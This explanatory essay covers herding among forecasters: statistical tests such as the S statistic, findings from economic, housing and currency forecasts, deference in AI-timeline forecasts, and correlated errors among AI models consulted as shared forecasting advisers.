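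Ask ten statisticians how many heads will come up in 100 tosses of a fair coin. All ten will say 50, and on average they will be off by about four. Their spread is zero, so the ratio of error to spread is infinite, though nobody copied anybody. More generally, if each forecast misses by a surprise that everyone shares plus an error of the forecaster's own:

Ratio of error to spread = √(1 + (shared surprise / spread)²)

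If shared surprises are typically five times as large as the differences between forecasters, the ratio is 5.1. Such surprises are common in company earnings. For example, a factory fire after analysts publish their forecasts makes all of the forecasts wrong by about the same amount.

Competent analysts may agree simply because they have the same information. Guedj and Bouchaud rejected this explanation, arguing that such large errors meant the information was ambiguous, which should have made analysts disagree. But clear information may still not help anyone predict an event such as a fire the following year. A high ratio therefore shows that forecasters were overconfident if they treated their agreement as a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't show that they copied one another. Disagreement is still a useful warning, since analysts' errors tended to be larger for companies they disagreed about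 more (a correlation of 0.46).

### The S statistic

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that allows for shared surprises. It treats an honest forecast as a median, so the result should be equally likely to be above or below it, whether the forecast is higher or lower than the consensus.

Suppose the consensus is 50 and a forecaster honestly expects 60, with a standard deviation of 13. If the forecaster herds and says 55, the result has only a 35% chance of falling below the published number. If the forecaster exaggerates and says 65, the chance is 65%. The S statistic averages this probability with its mirror image for forecasts below the consensus:

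S = ½ × [P(result below forecast, given forecast above consensus) + P(result above forecast, given forecast below consensus)]

Each probability measures how often forecasters went too far from the consensus. An S below 0.5 means herding, an S above 0.5 means anti-herding, and an S of 0.5 means neither.

| | P(result below forecast), forecasts above consensus | P(result above forecast), forecasts below consensus | S |
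|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts, no shared surprise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Herding, no shared surprise | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A general upward surprise | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

In the last row, nearly everyone's forecast was too low, including 80% of the forecasts above the consensus and 90% of those below it. S is 0.55, which suggests slight anti-herding, because the surprise lowers one probability while raising the other. Someone comparing error with spread would see a large shared error and might suspect copying, but forecasts can be too low as a group without herding.

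The test can't detect herding when the result is higher than every forecast, because the two probabilities are then 0 and 1, and S is 0.5 whether or not people copied. Researchers therefore need many results, including some that fall within the range of the forecasts.

The test also doesn't detect honest deference. A forecaster's honest median already takes account of what others have published, so someone in Cleo's position who reports 57% passes. A group whose members all learn from one mistaken person could still have an S of exactly 0.5.

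Slow updating can look like herding. Suppose growth collapses one year and recovers the next, and forecasters revise too little each time. In the bad year, 90 of 100 forecasts are below last month's consensus but still too high. In the good year, 90 of 100 are above it but still too low. If the other ten each year are on the wrong side of the consensus, both probabilities are 10 in 100 and S is 0.1. That result could come from forecasters copying last month's consensus or from forecasters being slow to change their own minds.

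Careless or overconfident forecasting, on the other hand, can look like anti-herding. If forecasts contain random mistakes, forecasts far above the consensus will tend to be too high and those far below it too low, which raises S above 0.5 even though nobody is trying to stand out.

### What researchers have found

Using this test, Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts forecasting company earnings anti-herded, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information. They concluded that the exaggeration was deliberate, partly because its size varied systematically with the number of analysts following the company. Guedj and Bouchaud inferred the opposite from similar forecasts. Gualdi and De Martino cite another study, which estimated that about 75% of analysts herded and 10% anti-herded. Bernhardt and colleagues' finding is better evidence than the error-to-spread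 ratio because shared surprises affect it less, but estimates for the same profession depend heavily on the method.

Rülke and colleagues applied the S statistic to 226,851 forecasts of economic growth made by 1,604 forecasters in 45 countries between 1989 and 2011. They compared each forecast with the previous month's consensus, leaving out the forecaster's own earlier number. For growth in the current year, S was significantly above 0.5 in 20 countries and significantly below it in nine. For the following year, it was significantly above 0.5 in 31 and significantly below it in five. Japanese forecasters anti-herded (about 0.6 for both years), Estonian forecasters herded (0.43 and 0.42), and Italian forecasters did neither.

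The countries with herding were mostly emerging economies. Crises helped explain this pattern, but income didn't. Rülke and colleagues used an index that counts how many of six kinds of crisis, such as a banking crisis or a currency crash, a country has in a year. With no crisis, S was about 0.57, and each extra kind of crisis lowered it by about 0.07, so two at once would bring it to 0.43. S also fell when forecasters had been revising their numbers heavily. Recessions by themselves had no statistically significant effect.

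Forecasters may herd to protect their reputations, since nobody blames a forecaster for missing a crash that everyone missed. But the researchers say they can't tell from their data what causes the herding. Slow updating could explain some of the low scores of crisis-prone countries over the whole period, though it is less convincing as an explanation of year-to-year changes within a country. Some forecasters may also have had nothing new to report. In July 2012, only 24 of the 68 British participants submitted updated figures. A forecaster who feels obliged to answer without having run a new forecast can safely stay near the last consensus.

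If Rülke and colleagues are right, the spread of published forecasts is a misleading measure of uncertainty. It exaggerates how much forecasters disagree in normal times and understates their disagreement in a crisis, when users most need an accurate measure.

Standing out can also reduce accuracy. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, studied more than 20,000 forecasts of how many homes builders would start. Forecasters anti-herded in all three countries, and in Canada and the United States they were less accurate when they anti-herded more strongly. Forecasts for the United States in February 2008 ranged widely, from 590,000 to 1.3 million homes.

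Currency forecasters also lean away from the consensus. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, covers nine currencies against the dollar up to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. About 77% of forecasters had an S above 0.5, compared with the roughly half expected if nobody leaned either way.

Allayioti and Garratt also tested whether forecasters who were above the consensus later turned out too high. In the results for individual currencies, about half of forecasters showed anti-herding, fewer than 2% showed herding, and the rest showed neither. (The paper's text gives a less lopsided split of 31% to 18%, which doesn't match those results.)

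A different test gave the opposite answer. When Allayioti and Garratt checked whether forecasters far from the consensus later revised towards it, almost nine in ten appeared to herd. But a forecaster whose last number was unusually high partly by chance will probably give a lower one next time, even without looking at anyone else's. The test also used the current consensus, which forecasters can't see while they are still contributing to it. When it used an older consensus that they could have seen, the share fell to just under half. Allayioti and Garratt think most of the remaining apparent herding is an artefact too, and conclude that forecasts differ mainly because of forecasters' differing views and noise, with perhaps some deliberate exaggeration.

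They explain the contrast with economic forecasting by arguing that currency strategists work for banks that want distinctive views to offer clients, while economists forecasting growth or inflation risk more by making a large error alone. Uncertainty had little effect on the currency forecasters, although Rülke and colleagues had found that it pushed growth forecasters together. Having distinctive views didn't make the currency forecasters accurate. One month ahead, the average forecast's errors were 30–53% larger than those from assuming that the exchange rate wouldn't change.

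## Evidence of herding among AI forecasters

Economists look for copying in thousands of forecasts whose outcomes are known. Far fewer AI forecasts have known outcomes, so most of the evidence is about whom forecasters listen to and what they see before they answer.

### Who defers to whom

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clarke (2022) argued that most people who state a date for AGI haven't worked it out for themselves. Such dates come up constantly on the forum. Clarke warned that if people treat one another's dates as independent when they all trace back to the same few people (say, ten), they will become much too sure of them.

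Suppose 100 people each adopt the forecast date of one of ten independent thinkers. If every thinker has ten followers, the average of the 100 dates contains as much evidence as ten separate opinions. If one thinker has 40 followers and the other nine share the remaining 60 equally, the average contains only as much evidence as five.

One reader reported being told by more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When pressed, some of them said they had heard it from clever people they trusted, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was proved right about a year later. Deferring to him gave them an accurate forecast, but their dozen or so forecasts amounted to one opinion.

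Hearing someone's reasons doesn't always solve the problem. Another reader pointed out that people may think they are weighing a technical argument when they are accepting it because of who made it, and that they may never have heard the counterarguments.

Clarke also asked readers whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and 91 answered. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) report in *Deference on AI timelines* that respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast based on trends in computing power. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving first choices more weight changed the order slightly.

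The respondents were volunteers from two related forums, and they answered before ChatGPT came out, so the names would probably be different now. They didn't say how much weight they gave each person. The share who answered "myself" may also be too high, because it is flattering to have one's own view, and Clarke suspects that people who had one were more eager to reply.

The survey also recorded only whom each respondent relied on, not whom that person relied on in turn. Clarke suspects that some of the less popular names were deferring to the popular ones. Suppose that, of 100 people, 20 rely on themselves, 30 on one leading forecaster and 50 on various others. If half of those 50 rely on someone who took their date from the leader, 55 people ultimately rely on the leader. Forecasters' views can also overlap without deference. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in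 one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

This kind of deference isn't herding, since someone who adopts Cotra's date may sincerely believe it. It can also be a good choice. Epoch AI reports that Cotra came third in AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025. But people who copy a good forecaster improve only their own accuracy and add no evidence to what the group already has.

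### What a visible crowd forecast does

Metaculus users can usually see the median of earlier forecasts, and someone with no time to study a question can copy it. Suppose five people who have studied a question say 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and ten others copy the median of 40%. Then news arrives, and three well-informed people post 80%. The median stays at 40%, though it would be 65% without the copies. The site also appears to have the opinions of 18 people, when ten of them only copied the median.

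Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. This reduces the influence of copied forecasts if they are old, but increases it if they are newer than the forecasts they repeat. A Metaculus analyst recalculated the site's crowd forecasts with each user left out in turn, and was surprised by how much a user who simply repeated the current median could change them.

There is little evidence that copying builds up as more people answer a question. A volunteer researcher studied 626 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved within a year. The middle half of the forecasts spanned about 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 points when it had 32, whereas it should have narrowed if later users mostly followed earlier ones. The median kept moving, by an average of 7.4 points between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd, and the direction of one move didn't predict the direction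 of the next. Users did tend to repeat the median, but they favored multiples of five even more.

Only some of these questions were about AI. The researcher also had no access to individual users' records, so the analysis could detect copying that increased over time, but not copying at a steady rate, such as one user in ten copying from the start.

### AI models as shared advisers

Asking an AI for a forecast now makes sense for most people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024 and fell to 22nd by October 2025 as AI systems overtook them. But if millions of people consult the same few models, they may make the same mistakes even without seeing one another's forecasts.

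*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how similar AI models' forecasting errors are. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and calculated each model's error as its probability minus the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

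The models may have met some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions, on which all three were confidently right, and found a correlation of 0.78 without them. By the formula for the effective number of independent questions, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro says 1.3, which is the limit for any number of such models.)

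A high correlation between the models' errors doesn't prove that they reason alike, though. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and each says 50% plus or minus a random ten points. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both errors depend mostly on how the coin lands. Spiro doesn't have forecasts from individual people on the same 568 questions, which would be the fair comparison. But the Metaculus crowd had a much better Brier score than the best model (0.084 against 0.161), so some of the models' errors were avoidable.

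Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Between the end of October 2022 and the following February, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the correct answers were often in the same direction. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining influence was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.36).

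This is weak evidence that people resisted the models. If the true effect was as large as Spiro's estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. None of the three models existed in early 2023, so nobody could have consulted them. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their median would not show whether a minority copied an AI.

The models may have learned their biases from people. Across five subjects, their pattern of errors closely matched the Metaculus crowd's before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28), though that change could easily be chance. On technology, the crowd overestimated the probability of yes by 25 points before ChatGPT and underestimated it by 8 points afterwards, but these figures come from only 16 and 8 questions.

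A randomised experiment is a better way to measure an adviser's influence. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, including an exchange rate and the number of AI papers that researchers would post in a month. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was told either to forecast carefully or to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Average error, in units of the control group's spread, was 0.89 for the control group, 0.68 with the careful adviser and 0.64 with the overconfident one.

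The researchers had predicted that a shared adviser would make the group's median less accurate, but they found no consistent loss of accuracy. However, one question about Bitcoin, which the table leaves out, confused many participants and distorted the averages.

| Without the Bitcoin question | Average individual error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasting advice | 0.67 | 0.15 |
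| Careful adviser | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased adviser | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased adviser made individuals more accurate but their median much less accurate, as one would expect if people's errors stopped cancelling out. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and it rests on five questions. The careful adviser made both individuals and their median more accurate, even though its own forecast for AI papers was 55% too low.

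Using several models instead of one helps only somewhat. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of one small model traded in a simulated market. The copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 copies instead of ten made almost no difference. Pairing different models lowered the correlation between errors from 0.68 to 0.40, which would make ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Part of the similarity came from training models to give the answers people prefer, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model family. But the models were answering quiz questions about common misconceptions, and their errors on real forecasts may be less alike.

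Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found useful differences between models on real forecasting questions. He fitted a weight for each of 15 models on questions that had already resolved. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for a simple average. That was only slightly better than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The weights favoured models with unusual errors over accurate ones, so Spiro's three models may be more alike than models in general.

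AI models can also copy others' judgments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models that could see earlier recommendations moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people had in an older experiment with music downloads. With stronger influence, the ratio was four. These ratios are rough because the tasks differed. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) reports that two models became 17–28% more accurate after seeing the human median, but that averaging the human and machine forecasts would have helped more. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), after models saw the analysts' consensus on company earnings, the share of their forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but their average error also increased.

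### Agreement without copying

A new model can shift everyone's forecasts at once. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that answers to AI Digest's survey were generally higher after OpenAI announced o3. On FrontierMath, o3's 24% was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. The AI researchers who moved their date for HLMI 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 also answered privately, with no audience to impress. So when well-known forecasters all revised their dates in the same direction in early 2026, they weren't necessarily copying one another.

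Shared figures can do the same. In AI Digest's survey, four of the starting figures turned out to be misleading, and forecasters' errors closely followed them.

| Question | Starting figure in the survey | Better figure | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | Too low |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | Too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified, after o3 | 71.7% | 62% | Too high |
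| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | Too high among later respondents |

Binksmith and colleagues hadn't known that an American government institute had already measured a score of 45% on Cybench. The median forecast of 62% was 27 points above the 35% that respondents saw. Adding 27 points to 45% gives 72%, and raising 45% by the same proportion gives 80%, close to the actual 82%. On SWE-Bench Verified, o3's 71.7% was its best result in five attempts, which the survey's rules didn't allow. In all four cases, the forecasts were wrong in the same direction as the starting figure, so respondents could have made the same mistake without seeing one another's answers.

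Like-minded people also tend to answer the same surveys. AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI unusually early, which means much of their agreement predated the survey. This selection effect is hard to separate from deference, because Kokotajlo, one of the people Clarke's respondents trusted most, leads the group that helped run AI Digest's survey. He and Cotra also both took part in it.

The strongest evidence against general herding is how much forecasters still disagree. In the XPT, months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. In LEAP's second wave, the middle half of experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at between 30% and 81%. Many of those with high forecasts cited the same remark by Hassabis, that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. This suggests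 shared sources, but many panellists either hadn't heard the remark or weren't convinced by it. Wide disagreement doesn't rule out copying within each camp, which is what Clarke feared.

### The standard tests applied to AI

The LEAP question is one of the few with a published spread and a known result. The spread was roughly 35 points, and the median expert gave a 60% chance to an event that happened, an error of 40 points. The ratio of typical error to spread is therefore about 1.5, well below the 7 or so that Guedj and Bouchaud found among analysts of European companies. But a yes-or-no question is a poor test of herding, because a perfectly calibrated group with the same median and spread would have an average ratio of about 1.7.

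Benchmark scores would be better, but AI Digest's charts show the spread of answers without giving a figure for it. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, the ratio would reach 7 only if the spread was about three points or less. On FrontierMath, the median missed by less than a point, so the ratio would be close to 1 for almost any spread. The same forecasters could therefore appear to herd on one question but not on another, depending on how far each result was from what they expected.

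Nobody seems to have calculated the S statistic for AI forecasts, and it couldn't detect herding in AI Digest's survey. When everyone answers a survey once, the natural consensus is the group's own median. If the result is above that median, it is also above every forecast in the lower half, so one of the two probabilities in S is 1. The same holds in reverse if the result is below the median. S is therefore at least 0.5 whether or not people herded, and only a value below 0.5 would indicate herding.

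A usable test of herding needs dated forecasts from individuals, the consensus each of them could see at the time, and results from several years, some of them within the range of the forecasts. Metaculus has such records. The XPT does too, because its participants forecast alone before joining groups, but only four of its resolved questions were about what AI can do.

### Remedies and their costs

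The simplest remedy is to collect private answers first, as the XPT did and as Metaculus does when it hides the median at the start of a question. Until the answers are shared, forecasters can't learn from better-informed people and readers see no forecast. Readers lose little if this period is short, because a median of two or three people is a poor guide anyway. On 163 of the Metaculus questions, the crowd's average Brier score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. But hiding the median doesn't prevent forecasters from relying on the same news, figures or AI advisers.

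Forecasters can also report what Clarke calls an independent impression, separately from the view they hold after taking other people's opinions into account. An independent impression can include other people's arguments, but not the fact that they believe something. The two views are hard to keep apart, and readers may quote the wrong one. One AI researcher publishes probabilities close to his independent impression to avoid starting a chain of deference. He says that deferring would move his median date later and widen his range, so he is knowingly publishing something other than his best forecast. If many people did this, their forecasts would lie too far from the consensus, and the S statistic would show anti-herding.

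Clarke mainly proposes that people name their sources. Someone might say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most, or that they don't know whom to defer to. This takes only a sentence, but it means admitting that one has no view of one's own. One reader had spent a year asking people whom they deferred to and had mostly got no answer. A named source may also be deferring to someone else, so one has to trace the chain further back.

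The usual advice for preventing herding among AI advisers is to vary the models and the evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, cites a study in which discussion made groups of different models more accurate but didn't help copies of one model. Giving each model different evidence also prevented herding, though no single model then sees all the evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on panels of AI advisers that agreed, and a single dissenting adviser partly relieved the pressure to conform. People's decisions didn't necessarily become more accurate.
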